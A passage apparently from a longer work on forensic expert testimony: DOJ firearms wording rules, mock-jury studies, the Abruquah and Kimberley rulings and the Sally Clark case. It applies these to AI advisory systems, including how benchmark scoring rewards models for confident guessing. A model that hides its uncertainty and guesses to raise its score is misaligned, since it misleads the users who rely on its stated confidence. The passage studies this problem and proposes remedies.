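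The firearms version took effect on August 16, 2023. It covers examiners who compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. They look first at class characteristics, which many guns share, and then at individual characteristics, the finer marks they believe distinguish one gun from another. The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Firearms/Toolmarks Discipline* (2023) allows an examiner to report that two marks came from the same source ("identified"), that they did not ("excluded"), or that the comparison was inconclusive.

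The bans correspond closely to the errors in the hair cases:

| Overclaim in hair testimony | Firearms rule |
|---|---|
| The hair came from this person and nobody else | No claim that two marks share a source to the exclusion of all others, and no appeal to "uniqueness" |
| Unsupported probabilities | No statistic or numerical probability, except one based on relevant and appropriate data |
| Past casework as proof of accuracy | Examiners may cite casework to describe their experience, but not as a direct measure of accuracy |

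Examiners also may not call the method infallible, say it has a zero error rate, or claim "absolute or 100% certainty." They may use the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" only if a judge or the law requires it.

The word "identified" is a serious weakness in the rules. An examiner who uses it gives the opinion that the probability of two different sources is "so small that it is negligible." Few jurors would see much difference between that and certainty. Under the rules, the conclusion is not based on a statistically derived measurement, so the examiner can call a probability negligible without having calculated it. Because examiners don't have to recite the definitions in court, a jury may hear "identified" and never learn that it is an opinion about probability.

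The Department of Justice has been more careful with clothing fibers. Its *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Textile Fiber Discipline* (2018) lets examiners report that two fibers could share a source only if they explain that other, indistinguishable sources are possible. The firearms rules require no such warning with an identification. Firearms examiners would answer that the marks a gun leaves are far more distinctive than fibers from a mass-produced fabric. They may be right, but establishing that requires validation studies rather than a definition.

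Enforcement is also limited. Defendants have no legal right to rely on the rules, which bind only the department's own examiners. Olson (2020) advised defense lawyers in *New Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports Documents Published by US DOJ* that many people nonetheless treat the rules as best practice. The rules spread slowly. The firearms manual that Oklahoma's state investigation bureau put into effect in October 2025 still lists the 2019 version among its references (OSBI, 2025).

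### Whether jurors notice violations

The rules would need less outside enforcement if jurors could recognize a banned claim. Cassidy Koolmees, then a graduate student at Florida International University, and colleagues tested whether they could. Mock jurors listened to a full simulated trial in which the forensic expert broke the department's rules between zero and five times, depending on the version. They then gave a verdict and rated the expert and the evidence.

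Springer reports in a summary for a forensic statistics center that jurors found the expert equally credible and the evidence equally strong, useful and clear, regardless of how many rules the expert had broken. Only their ratings of the evidence's quality differed significantly. Springer also mentions a change in guilty verdicts between the version with no violations and those with four or five, but doesn't give its size or explain how it fits with the statement that only the quality ratings differed.

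Training may help jurors. In *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors*, LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023) had participants read a case summary and then rate five statements that broke the rules. Those who first watched a short video about forensic testimony gave both the statements and the expert lower ratings. The researchers reported in FIU News' *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* that the video did not make participants distrust fingerprint evidence in general. This is evidence against another explanation for the lower ratings, that the video might have made people suspicious of all experts, which was possible because every statement they rated was a bad one. However, rating single statements right after a lesson is much easier than noticing a bad one in the middle of a long trial.

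### Developers' rules on confidence

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, including how they should express confidence. The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked possible responses from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Under the 2025 editions, the model should mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. Under the version of Anthropic's constitution published in January 2026, its model Claude should be calibrated and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers as a failure of honesty and discourages needless caveats.

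Both developers therefore count excessive hedging as a fault, while the Justice Department's rules mostly address overclaiming. OpenAI ranks a hedged correct answer below one stated plainly. This improves on the courts' approach, because an examiner who called every comparison inconclusive would be no help to anyone but would still comply fully with the firearms bans.

The department's rules, however, are much more specific than either developer's document. A supervisor can read a transcript and check whether the examiner cited career casework as proof of accuracy. Checking whether a model conveyed more confidence than it had is harder, because someone first has to measure its calibration. Neither developer's document attaches a defined probability to words such as "likely." Both set a goal for training, which a model may not meet.

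### Why training rewards guessing

A model can break its developer's rules on confidence because other parts of its training reward it for doing so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that many tests, like the usual training reward, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. These tests also give 0 for "I don't know," so guessing can never lower a model's score. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right can expect 0.1 points if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know." Developers who train on such tests, or use them to choose between versions of a model, will therefore favor one that always answers. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know."

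Some of the errors arise earlier, when the model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out if they rarely appear in its training text. Kalai and colleagues showed that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It could avoid those errors by declining to answer, but the usual scoring discourages that.

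OpenAI published a striking comparison alongside the paper, using the short factual questions of the SimpleQA test:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone the older model, o4-mini, comes out slightly ahead, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. Suppose a right answer earns one point and declining earns zero. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold *t*, it should lose *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is three points. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right can then expect 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points from answering, so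 it should decline. With a 90 percent chance, it can expect 0.9 − (0.1 × 3) = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

An AI advisory system often should not stay silent when its confidence is below the threshold. A doctor with a puzzling patient may well want a diagnosis that has a 60 percent chance of being right, as long as the system states that chance. The rewards for calibration described in the previous section suit such cases better, because they let the model answer and penalize it only for misstating its confidence.

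### Checking answers for banned claims

A developer or a hospital could adapt the Justice Department's list for an AI advisory system and have software check every answer before the user sees it. The software could flag claims of infallibility, percentages with no source, and appeals to the system's vast training as proof that it is right. It could screen a few thousand answers in minutes, while the FBI took years to read that many documents.

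The last two are the more valuable targets. A language model can easily produce "there is an 87 percent chance", and the reader can't tell an invented number from a measured one. The department's exception for relevant and appropriate data would also work well in software. The checker could let a percentage through only if it came from a calibration record for that kind of question or from a source the answer names.

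How strongly a model may state a claim has to depend on the method behind it, so a flat ban on certainty would be a mistake. If a model has proved a theorem and had a computer check every step, it should present the theorem as proved, and forcing it to add "this may be wrong" would misinform the user. A list of forbidden words can't account for the method. A second model could judge whether the evidence supports the claim, but evaluators would have to test that model too, on answers for which they already know how strong the claim should be.

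The hair cases also suggest checking whole conversations. Menges was cautious until people kept pressing her, and a user who asks "but is it cancer, yes or no?" four times may get a firmer fourth answer without any new evidence. The cases also suggest not steering the system toward stock phrases like "consistent with," which pass almost any filter. If a checker blocks "this is melanoma" but accepts "consistent with melanoma," the patient may be just as frightened and know even less about the odds.

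A filter of this kind catches bad wording, and a system can word its answers impeccably and still give the wrong ones.

### Auditing past advice

Finding wrong answers requires comparing old advice with what turned out to be true. The FBI did only part of this in its review, grading the language of the testimony and leaving the accuracy of the hair associations to DNA tests in individual cases. It offered free DNA testing when a court ordered it or a prosecutor asked, and the Justice Department committed to notifying the affected defendants. Most of the trials had been in state courts, and each state could decide whether to reopen them.

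Voluntary reviews outside the FBI have gone poorly. In 2013 the body that accredited American crime laboratories encouraged them to review their old hair testimony but did not require it, according to the National Institute of Justice. Ten years later, Cole and colleagues could identify only 17 states with some form of review, and none had published its results.

An organization that uses an AI advisory system can audit its advice much better if it plans ahead. A hospital could record each piece of advice with the model version and stated confidence, then compare a random sample with confirmed diagnoses six months later. The sample should include cases that went well, because an audit that starts from known failures, as a study of exonerations must, can't show how often the advice was good or whether doctors were wrong to ignore it.

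If the system calls a mole harmless and nobody removes it, there may never be a laboratory result to check the answer against, so the audit will miss some of the most dangerous mistakes. The hospital can reduce this problem by following up a random selection of patients whom the system reassured. It also has to keep medical records long enough to warn people, which conflicts with the usual advice to delete personal data promptly. The retention period should reflect how long mistakes usually take to be discovered, and exonerees in the hair cases had served more than 15 years on average.

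## Limits on firearms testimony and how jurors heard them

Since the mid-2000s, some American judges have limited what firearms examiners may tell a jury. Examiners could once say that a bullet "matched" the defendant's gun, but some courts now let them say only that its marks are "consistent with" that gun. The judges assumed that jurors would notice the difference, but when researchers tested the new wording on mock jurors, who read or watch a simulated trial and give a verdict, most of it had no effect.

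### How examiners compare bullets

The inside of a gun is harder than its ammunition, so each shot leaves marks on the bullet and its cartridge case. An examiner fires test bullets from the suspect's gun and puts them under a comparison microscope next to a bullet from the crime scene. Most examiners follow a method published by their professional body, the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners. They first check the class characteristics described earlier, such as the number of grooves in the barrel and the direction they twist, and rule the gun out if these differ. Otherwise they decide whether the finer marks are similar enough to call an identification.

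Some fine marks appear on more than one gun, because an imperfection in a factory tool can leave similar scratches in many barrels before the tool wears or someone refinishes it. The examiner has to separate these "subclass" marks from marks unique to one gun, and no published standard explains how. A 2007 study of two pistols shipped to the same shop on the same day reported "alarming similarities" between their marks.

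The association accepts that identification is subjective. Its method requires "sufficient agreement," meaning more agreement than the best ever seen between different guns, and so much that another source is a "practical impossibility." The association sets no numerical threshold for this. Scott McVeigh, a police examiner in Maryland, could not tell a court the smallest number of matching features he had ever relied on, and would not say whether it might have been two.

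A subjective method can still be accurate, and the way to find out is to give examiners bullets whose source the researchers know.

### What counts as an error

The largest test described in the Maryland case came from the Ames Laboratory, which belongs to the U.S. Department of Energy. In a study completed in 2020, 173 examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases of unknown origin with others from a known gun. They could answer "identification," "elimination," or one of three grades of "inconclusive," which run from almost an identification to almost an elimination. The justices in *Abruquah v. State* (2023), a decision of the Supreme Court of Maryland, went through the results at length. These are the first-round figures for bullets:

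| Examiner's answer | Bullets from the same gun | Bullets from different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,076 | 20 |
| Inconclusive | 288 | 1,861 |
| Elimination | 41 | 961 |
| Total | 1,405 | 2,842 |

The most dangerous mistakes are the 20 false identifications, because each could help to convict an innocent person. But the error rate for bullets from different guns depends almost entirely on what one does with the 1,861 inconclusive answers:

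| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept them as proper answers | 20 ÷ 2,842 | 0.7% |
| Leave them out | 20 ÷ 981 | 2.0% |
| Count those nearest to an identification as false identifications | about 288 ÷ 2,842 | 10.1% |
| Count them all as errors | 1,881 ÷ 2,842 | 66.2% |

David Faigman, a law school dean who testified for the defense, favored counting every inconclusive answer as an error. He argued that every bullet either came from the gun or didn't, so "I don't know" is a wrong answer, as it would be on a true-or-false exam. Taking both columns together, he put the error rate for bullets at 53 percent and compared it to flipping a coin. The comparison is misleading because a coin flip always gives a definite answer and is wrong half the time, whereas 97 percent of the examiners' definite answers were right.

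The low rates also depend on how freely examiners answered "inconclusive," and nobody knows whether they do so as freely in real cases, when they work for the police on damaged bullets. If they called even some of those doubtful comparisons identifications, the false identification rate would rise quickly. An average rate also doesn't show whether a few poor examiners made most of the errors. In an earlier Ames study of cartridge cases, five people made 20 of the 22 false identifications.

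Jurors cannot tell from any of the four rates how often an identification is wrong, because that also depends on how often the police send in the right gun. If examiners performed as they did in the 2020 study and received 10,000 bullets, 1,000 of them from the suspect's gun, they would correctly match about 766 of those to the gun and wrongly match about 63 of the others. About 8 percent of their identifications would then be false. If half the bullets came from the suspect's gun, the share would be about 1 percent.

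The study also measured consistency. Examiners who unknowingly received the same bullets again gave the same answer for 79 percent of the matching sets and 65 percent of the non-matching ones. When the bullets went to a different examiner, the two examiners agreed on 68 percent of the matching sets and 31 percent of the non-matching ones. Much of that disagreement was over which grade of inconclusive applied. More reassuringly, of the 19 false identifications that went to a second examiner, none was repeated.

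Laboratories have a second examiner review identifications, but the second examiner normally knows the first one's conclusion. James Hamby, who testified for the state after nearly 50 years in the field, could not recall a case in which the second examiner had disagreed. The study suggests that a second opinion catches mistakes when it is independent, so a review that never produces a disagreement probably catches few of them.

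### From "match" to "cannot be excluded"

For most of the twentieth century, courts admitted firearms identification with little question. As late as 2007, a federal judge in Georgia let an examiner testify "to a 100% degree of certainty." A Massachusetts judge had set a limit in 2006, allowing identification only to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty," a phrase adapted from medical testimony. In 2008, a New York judge let an examiner say only that it was "more likely than not" that the ammunition came from the same gun.

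Judges became more skeptical after critical reports from the National Research Council in 2008 and 2009 and the president's science advisers in 2016. The rulings of Paul Grimm, a Maryland judge, show the change. In 2010 he recommended letting an examiner declare a match as long as he stated no degree of certainty. In 2018 he allowed McVeigh to testify only that the marks were "consistent with" those of the recovered gun. McVeigh could not say that the same gun had fired the cartridges or express any level of confidence.

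A New York federal judge set a similar limit in 2019, in *United States v. Shipp*. The order, quoted in Temple Law's *“Bullet” Points*, let a detective say that the marks were "consistent with" the gun and that the gun "cannot be excluded" as their source, but not that it was the source to any degree of certainty. The judge used the two phrases together, as if they meant much the same thing.

These judges were in the minority. The Justice Department's wording rules, for example, still let its own examiners say "identified."

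### Why Maryland's judges disagreed

In August 2012, police found Ivan Aguirre-Herrera with five gunshot wounds in the Maryland house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. Abruquah told them where he kept his two guns. A jury convicted him of murder after McVeigh, a firearms examiner, testified that four bullets and a fragment had been fired from one of the guns, a Taurus revolver. The trial judge had forbidden any claim of certainty, so McVeigh stated his conclusion without a caveat.

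In June 2023, the Supreme Court of Maryland overturned the conviction by four votes to three. An examiner could testify that the marks on the bullets were consistent or inconsistent with those from the Taurus, the majority held, but could not say without qualification that the Taurus had fired them. There was too great an analytical gap between the method and that conclusion. The majority had several reasons:

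- Each examiner sets a personal threshold for an identification.
- Error rates from studies might not hold in real cases, particularly since the participants knew they were taking part in a study.
- Accuracy varied with the gun. Examiners correctly identified 90 percent of matching Beretta bullets but only 57 percent of matching Ruger bullets, and there was little evidence about where a Taurus would fall.
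- McVeigh had no bullets from other revolvers made in the same production run, so he could not rule those guns out.

Justice Hotten, joined by Justice Eaves, thought these were questions about how much weight the testimony deserved, which jurors could decide for themselves after hearing the criticisms. The trial judge had heard five days of evidence and considered every factor the law prescribed, and an appeals court was not supposed to overrule him just because it would have decided differently.

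Justice Gould defended the method. He argued that when an examiner testifies to an identification, only the reliability of definite answers matters. Leaving out the inconclusive answers gives a false identification rate of 2 percent. The president's science advisers, on whom the majority relied, had recommended calculating the rate this way and had suggested that it should be under 5 percent for a reliable method. Gould also complained that the majority left trial judges "rudderless" by never saying what error rate would be acceptable.

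He also responded to the suspicion that examiners chose "inconclusive" to protect their scores, noting that their instructions did not explain how the researchers would count that answer. Hardly anyone chose "inconclusive" in older studies, but in those studies every bullet matched one of the known bullets, so examiners could work by elimination.

Gould is more convincing about how to count. The majority is more convincing when it doubts that the figures apply to casework, where the second review isn't blind and the bullets are often in worse condition. But neither Gould nor the majority asked how jurors would understand "consistent with." Abruquah's lawyers had proposed the narrower "cannot be excluded," and the majority saw no need to confine examiners to it. The first experiment comparing such phrases had been published three years earlier, but the court considered only the evidence that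 had been before the trial judge.

Maryland examiners sometimes use the narrower phrase. As Mealey's reported in *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025), an appeals court approved testimony that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of ammunition from two crime scenes.

### Trying the wording on mock jurors

Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) reported that first experiment in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*. They recruited participants through online panels, gave them a criminal case with firearms evidence, and varied only how the examiner worded the conclusion. The versions included phrases used by examiners, recommended by government bodies, or imposed by judges in actual cases. About 200 people saw each version. They gave a verdict, rated the expert and the evidence, and estimated how likely it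 was that the defendant's gun had fired the bullet.

Participants convicted more often when the examiner declared a match than when the examiner did not. Different wordings of the match produced similar verdicts and likelihood estimates, except that "cannot exclude the defendant's gun" significantly lowered both the conviction rate and the estimates.

The obvious gap was the phrase Maryland went on to choose. Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), in *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, filled it. Their participants read a case file and decided whether the state had proved beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant had fired a gun in a public place. A judge's summary, quoted in Stetson University's *Words Count*, gives the results of one experiment:

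| What the examiner said | Guilty votes |
|---|---|
| The bullet was identified as coming from the defendant's gun | 47.3% |
| The marks were consistent with the defendant's gun | 47.6% |
| The defendant's gun could not be excluded | 32.7% |

Jurors who heard the Maryland wording, "consistent with," were just as ready to convict as those who heard an outright identification. Careless reading probably doesn't explain this, because the third group read the same case and reacted strongly to a different phrase. Scientists know that marks "consistent with" one gun might also be consistent with others, but ordinary listeners apparently take the phrase to mean that the gun made the marks.

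"Cannot exclude" lowers convictions, but that doesn't necessarily make it the right phrase, because it can understate the examiner's finding. In the 2020 Ames study, examiners made an identification for 77 percent of bullets from the same gun and 0.7 percent of bullets from different guns. An identification was therefore about 109 times as likely for bullets from the same gun, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. Taken literally, "cannot exclude" covers every answer except an elimination. Examiners gave one of those answers for 97 percent of same-gun bullets and 66 percent of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A juror who understands the phrase that way learns very little about whether the gun was the source, even if the examiner made an identification.

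The phrase "cannot exclude" understates strong evidence if the study's figures hold in real cases, but it may be about right if examiners are much less accurate in those cases. The jury experiments can't show which is true, because in an invented case there is no fact about who fired the gun.

### Cross-examination, opposing experts and the expert's manner

Both Maryland dissents relied on the traditional remedy for doubtful testimony, which is to let the other side challenge it. In the second experiment of their 2020 study, Garrett and colleagues also gave some participants a cross-examination of the firearms examiner. It did not change the verdicts or how participants saw the evidence. A more skillful cross-examination might have done better, but the result counts against assuming that any competent questioning will correct an overclaim.

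Opposing experts did affect verdicts. In *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich tested two kinds of defense expert, a firearms examiner who disagreed with the prosecution's examiner and a research scientist who explained the method's limits without giving an opinion on the bullet. Most participants who heard only the prosecution's examiner voted to convict, but guilty votes fell significantly when the defense called an expert. Participants also thought it less likely that the defendant had fired the gun and rated firearms examination in general as less reliable, although the size of these effects depended on the kind of expert.

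One likely reason is that an opposing expert gives jurors a rival account from someone with similar authority, while a cross-examining lawyer offers only doubts. But defendants benefit only if they can find an expert. Gould thought it significant that Abruquah had not hired an examiner to recheck the bullets, and he pointed to a referral list on the website of the examiners' association. The majority replied that no evidence showed that any examiner would have taken the work.

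How experts present themselves also matters, and a hedge meant to lower jurors' trust can raise it. In the Schweitzer experiments mentioned earlier, mock jurors found fingerprint evidence more credible when the expert admitted possible error, perhaps because people who already trusted fingerprints took the admission as a sign of honesty.

### How far to trust mock juries

Participants in these firearms experiments were deciding an invented case, and their verdicts had no real consequences. The published results are individual verdicts, while real jurors deliberate. Deliberation could help if one juror points out that "consistent with" doesn't mean "came from," but it could also spread the misunderstanding to jurors who had understood the phrase correctly. The effect of any wording also depends on the other evidence; a phrase about the bullet would change few minds in a case with a clear video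 of the shooting.

For these reasons, the percentages are a poor guide to real conviction rates. The comparisons between groups are more trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned the version they read. Real trials have no such random assignment, so a judge who compares past verdicts under different wordings can't tell whether the wording or the strength of the case made the difference. Koolmees's mock jurors, who heard a full simulated trial, were also largely insensitive to an expert's wording.

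The researchers are not entirely neutral. Garrett and Scurich worked on all three firearms papers. Faigman, who joined them for the one on "consistent with," had testified for Abruquah, and Gutierrez was a public defender who challenged firearms evidence in Chicago. Garrett and his coauthors registered their hypotheses for the 2020 experiments in advance, which made it harder to pick convenient results afterward. A replication by a team with no connection to these cases would still be useful.

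### The Kimberley ruling

The wording research came up in a Chicago courtroom in 2025, in the murder case *People v. Kimberley*. An important piece of evidence was a cartridge case found in a car four months after the killing. An analyst at the Illinois State Police laboratory concluded that it matched cartridge cases from the scene.

The defense first asked for a Frye hearing on whether scientists generally accept the method. Judge Al Maldonado refused because Illinois courts treat that question as settled. Instead, he held a hearing under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value. UIC Law, a Chicago law school where the judge and one of the original defense lawyers teach, called it the first such hearing on firearms evidence in Illinois.

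After four defense experts testified over four days, Maldonado barred the analyst's opinion on July 1, 2025. He found that examiners' error rates were unknown and that the laboratory did not shield its analysts from information about the case that could bias them. Their yearly proficiency tests also counted "inconclusive" as a correct answer. A defense lawyer said afterward that error rates might be as high as 66 percent, a figure that probably comes from counting every inconclusive answer in the Ames study as a mistake.

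Maldonado also drew on the experiment by Garrett and colleagues on "consistent with." A judge worried about overclaiming can ordinarily admit the opinion with weaker wording, but this doesn't protect the defendant if jurors still hear an identification. The judge could have tried "cannot exclude," which did affect mock jurors. Instead, he let the state show that all the cartridge cases were .40 caliber, which gives the jury a similar fact without an examiner's authority behind it.

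The ruling has not been widely followed. In *People v. Wells* (2026), the Appellate Court of Illinois rejected a murder defendant's claim that his lawyer should have challenged the firearms testimony. The court treated *Kimberley* as a decision about issues specific to that case and said that the admissibility of such testimony remains settled in the state. The order is not binding precedent, but it suggests that most Illinois juries will continue to hear examiners identify a specific gun as the source of a bullet or cartridge case.

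### Testing a warning before relying on it

Developers of AI advisory systems are in much the same position as the Maryland court. They add a phrase such as "this may not apply to you" because they believe it will make users more careful, but they seldom have evidence about that particular phrase. They can get that evidence far more easily than a court. A judge writes wording for one trial and never learns how it affected the verdict, while a developer may send the same warning to a million people and can test it on a few thousand first.

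An AI system might advise people at home about pain in one calf. Most of them will have a strained muscle, but a few will have a blood clot, which can kill if it travels to the lungs. The developer would want a warning that sends people at high risk to a doctor the same day, but not everyone else.

The test needs two patient descriptions based on past cases with confirmed diagnoses. In the low-risk one, say, 2 of every 100 similar patients turned out to have a clot, and in the high-risk one, 30 of every 100. Each participant imagines being one of these patients and, by random assignment, either gets no advice or reads one of four messages:

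1. "This is most likely a muscle strain."
2. "Your symptoms are consistent with a muscle strain."
3. "This is most likely a muscle strain, but a blood clot can't be ruled out."
4. "This is most likely a muscle strain, but about 30 in 100 people with symptoms like yours have a blood clot." (The low-risk version gives 2 in 100.)

Participants then say what they would do in the next 24 hours and how likely they think a clot is. The main result is the gap between the share of high-risk and low-risk participants who would see a doctor that day. With invented figures, the outcome might look like this:

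| Message | Low risk, would see a doctor | High risk, would see a doctor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 1. No hedge | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| 2. "Consistent with" | 15% | 21% | 6 points |
| 3. "Can't be ruled out" | 62% | 67% | 5 points |
| 4. Number | 22% | 70% | 48 points |

Message 3 would send most of the low-risk patients to a doctor and still leave a third of the high-risk ones at home. A developer who checked only whether users noticed the warning would be pleased with it, because it changes behavior more than any hedge in the firearms experiments did. The firearms researchers could not have detected this kind of failure, since their cases had no right answer. A developer using medical cases can detect it by knowing how many patients of each kind had clots.

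Real results could differ, and the number might work poorly because some people may find "30 in 100" reassuring. Participants' own risk estimates would help explain such a result. If they put the risk at about 30 percent and stayed home anyway, they understood the message and need clearer advice about what to do. If they put it at 5 percent, the wording failed to convey the risk.

About 400 people in each of the ten groups, or 4,000 in all, would usually be enough to detect a 15-point difference between the gaps that two messages produce. The developer should decide in advance how large a gap a message must produce, and should recruit people like the eventual users. Many of these users will be older than typical online panelists, and some will be in pain and frightened. Participants should also be able to ask the system follow-up questions, because its answer to a question like "so it's just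 a strain?" may undo the warning.

People don't always do what they say they would do, so a message that passes the test should next go to a limited number of real users, with a doctor checking the high-risk cases. The developer can then count how many users actually sought care. The developer should test the message again if its wording, language or audience changes. For example, a message that works for patients may annoy emergency doctors, who already know that a clot is possible and want to know how likely it is.

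If no wording works, the developer could follow Maldonado and withhold the conclusion, so that the system arranges an examination without giving a diagnosis. The group that got no advice shows the harm this would do. When a court excludes weak evidence, the prosecution has to prove its case some other way, but a patient who gets no answer may stay at home. Imperfect advice can be better than none if it brings in more of the people with clots.

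A hedge that fails the test may still belong in the answer if it is true, but the developer can't count it as protection for the patient. Maryland had a sound reason to stop examiners from claiming more than their method supports, whether or not jurors noticed, and a doctor reading the same message might make good use of the hedge.

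## The Sally Clark case and the duties of experts in England

American reformers mostly tried to control how experts word their conclusions. English courts also place duties on experts about what they must disclose, what they must do when a question falls outside their field, and when they must correct their evidence. A judge had set out most of these duties by 1993, but they did not prevent the wrongful conviction of Sally Clark in 1999.

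### How the figure reached the jury

Clark was a solicitor in Cheshire. Her son Christopher died in December 1996 at 11 weeks old, and his brother Harry died in January 1998 at 8 weeks. The pathologist Alan Williams first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection. After finding what he took for signs of shaking in Harry, he said instead that there was evidence that someone had smothered Christopher. Prosecutors charged Clark with both murders. The Court of Appeal explained in *R v Clark* (2003) that the case depended on medical evidence because nobody had noticed any suspicious injury while the boys were alive.

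Jurors might have thought that both boys died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), in which a baby dies and a thorough examination finds no cause. To counter this, the prosecution relied on Roy Meadow, a prominent pediatrician. His figure came from a draft report by a national inquiry into infant deaths, according to a case summary in LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*. The inquiry had estimated the risk of a cot death at 1 in 8,543 for families like the Clarks, with no smokers, at least one wage earner and a mother over 26. Squaring this gives the risk of two:

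1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849, or about 1 in 73 million

Britain had about 700,000 births a year, so Meadow told the jury that such a double death would happen about once a century. He also compared its likelihood to that of backing a long-odds winner of the Grand National, a horse race, year after year. In November 1999 the jury convicted Clark by ten votes to two.

### Why the figure was wrong and misleading

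Multiplying the two risks is valid only if one cot death in a family has no effect on the chance of another. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) protested that nobody had shown this and that it was probably false. Brothers share genes and a home, so whatever made the first baby vulnerable may also affect the second. If a first cot death made a second ten times as likely, or about 1 in 854, the chance of two would be about 1 in 7.3 million. The tenfold increase is only an illustration, but the Society was almost certain that the error in the actual figure counted against Clark.

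The Court of Appeal could see that the figure was implausible from a program Clark had joined after Christopher's death. The program advises and monitors parents who have already lost a baby to cot death. If 1 in 73 million were right, second cot deaths would almost never happen, and the program would be a waste of effort.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) adds two more criticisms. The "once a century" claim applied a risk for families like the Clarks to every birth in the country. The researchers had also used the same data to choose the family characteristics and to calculate the risk for families that had them, which can bias the result.

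Even a correct figure could have misled the jury. Some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental, which confuses the rarity of an event with the probability that the defendant is innocent. Statisticians call this the prosecutor's fallacy. Two cot deaths in a family are very rare, but so are two murders, and the jury already knew that two babies had died. What mattered was how likely each explanation was compared with the other. (A likelihood ratio has this kind of comparison built in.)

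The mathematician Ray Hill estimated in 2004 that double cot deaths outnumber double infant murders by between 4.5 and 9 to 1. If those were the only two explanations, a mother in Clark's position would have an 82 to 90 percent chance of being innocent before anyone looked at the medical evidence. That evidence could greatly raise or lower the probability.

A defense expert, Professor Berry, warned the jurors about the squaring, and the judge tried to play the figure down. The Court of Appeal suspected that the figure had a major effect anyway. In the firearms experiments described earlier, opposing experts reduced guilty votes, but they did not have to counter such a memorable number. No one had asked the judge to exclude the figure, although the Court of Appeal later thought excluding it would have been wisest.

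### The test results the jury never heard

Clark lost her first appeal in October 2000. The judges accepted that the statistics were flawed but considered the other evidence overwhelming. Her husband then discovered laboratory records that none of the lawyers had seen.

Williams had sent samples of Harry's blood, tissue and spinal fluid for testing, and the laboratory had found *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections. The hospital's microbiologist thought it unlikely to have contributed to the death, and Williams agreed. They may have been right. At the second appeal, one specialist thought infection could have killed Harry, another thought it didn't fit the evidence, and the judges found them equally impressive.

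But Williams had left the results out of all three of his statements for the trial. The jury asked, "Are there blood tests for Harry?" Williams returned to the witness box and gave factually accurate answers, but he still didn't mention the abnormal findings.

He later explained that he reported additional results only if they were relevant to the cause of death. The judges considered this the same as saying, "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it." They gave the example of a man with a bullet wound in the head who also has severe heart disease. The pathologist may be certain that the bullet killed him, but must still record the heart disease and explain why it played no part.

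The court overturned both convictions in January 2003, after Clark had spent more than three years in prison.

### The disciplinary case against Meadow

Clark's father complained to the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. In July 2005 its panel found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct and struck him off the medical register.

Meadow appealed, and in February 2006 a High Court judge, Andrew Collins, reversed the decision. He also ruled that regulators could not discipline expert witnesses over their evidence unless a judge had referred the matter to them. Dyer (2006) called this second ruling unexpected in *GMC appeals against extending immunity for expert witnesses*, and Meadow's own lawyers had not asked for it. Collins wanted to assure experts that if they gave evidence honestly and in good faith, they would not face proceedings brought by someone it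 had upset.

That immunity lasted eight months. The Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006) reports that the Court of Appeal rejected it but held, by two votes to one, that Meadow was not guilty of serious professional misconduct. The Court of Appeal's *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006) records that even the regulator had stopped asking for his removal from the register.

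Meadow's defense of his evidence became the title of a CAUSEweb article for statistics teachers, *I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statistician*. Jurors give a quoted number much of the authority of the person quoting it, even when, as here, that person didn't invent the figure. The General Medical Council found Williams guilty of serious professional misconduct for keeping a result from the other experts, and barred him from Home Office pathology work for three years. His penalty was heavier than Meadow's for an honest mistake in statistics, although the statistic may have contributed as much to Clark's conviction as the withheld result did.

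### What English courts require of experts

The duties come from a 1993 shipping case, *The Ikarian Reefer*. A ship had run aground and burned, and the insurers refused to pay because they believed the owners had done it deliberately. The judge, Peter Cresswell, thought that some experts had misunderstood their role and made the trial longer, so he listed their responsibilities. Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules and Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules, together with the official directions that accompany them, now impose much the same duties. An expert must:

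- stay within their field, and make clear when a question falls outside it;
- summarize the range of opinion where experts disagree, and give reasons for their own view;
- take account of facts that could count against their opinion;
- state any qualification the opinion needs, and call it provisional if there is too little information;
- promptly tell the parties about a change of mind on anything important.

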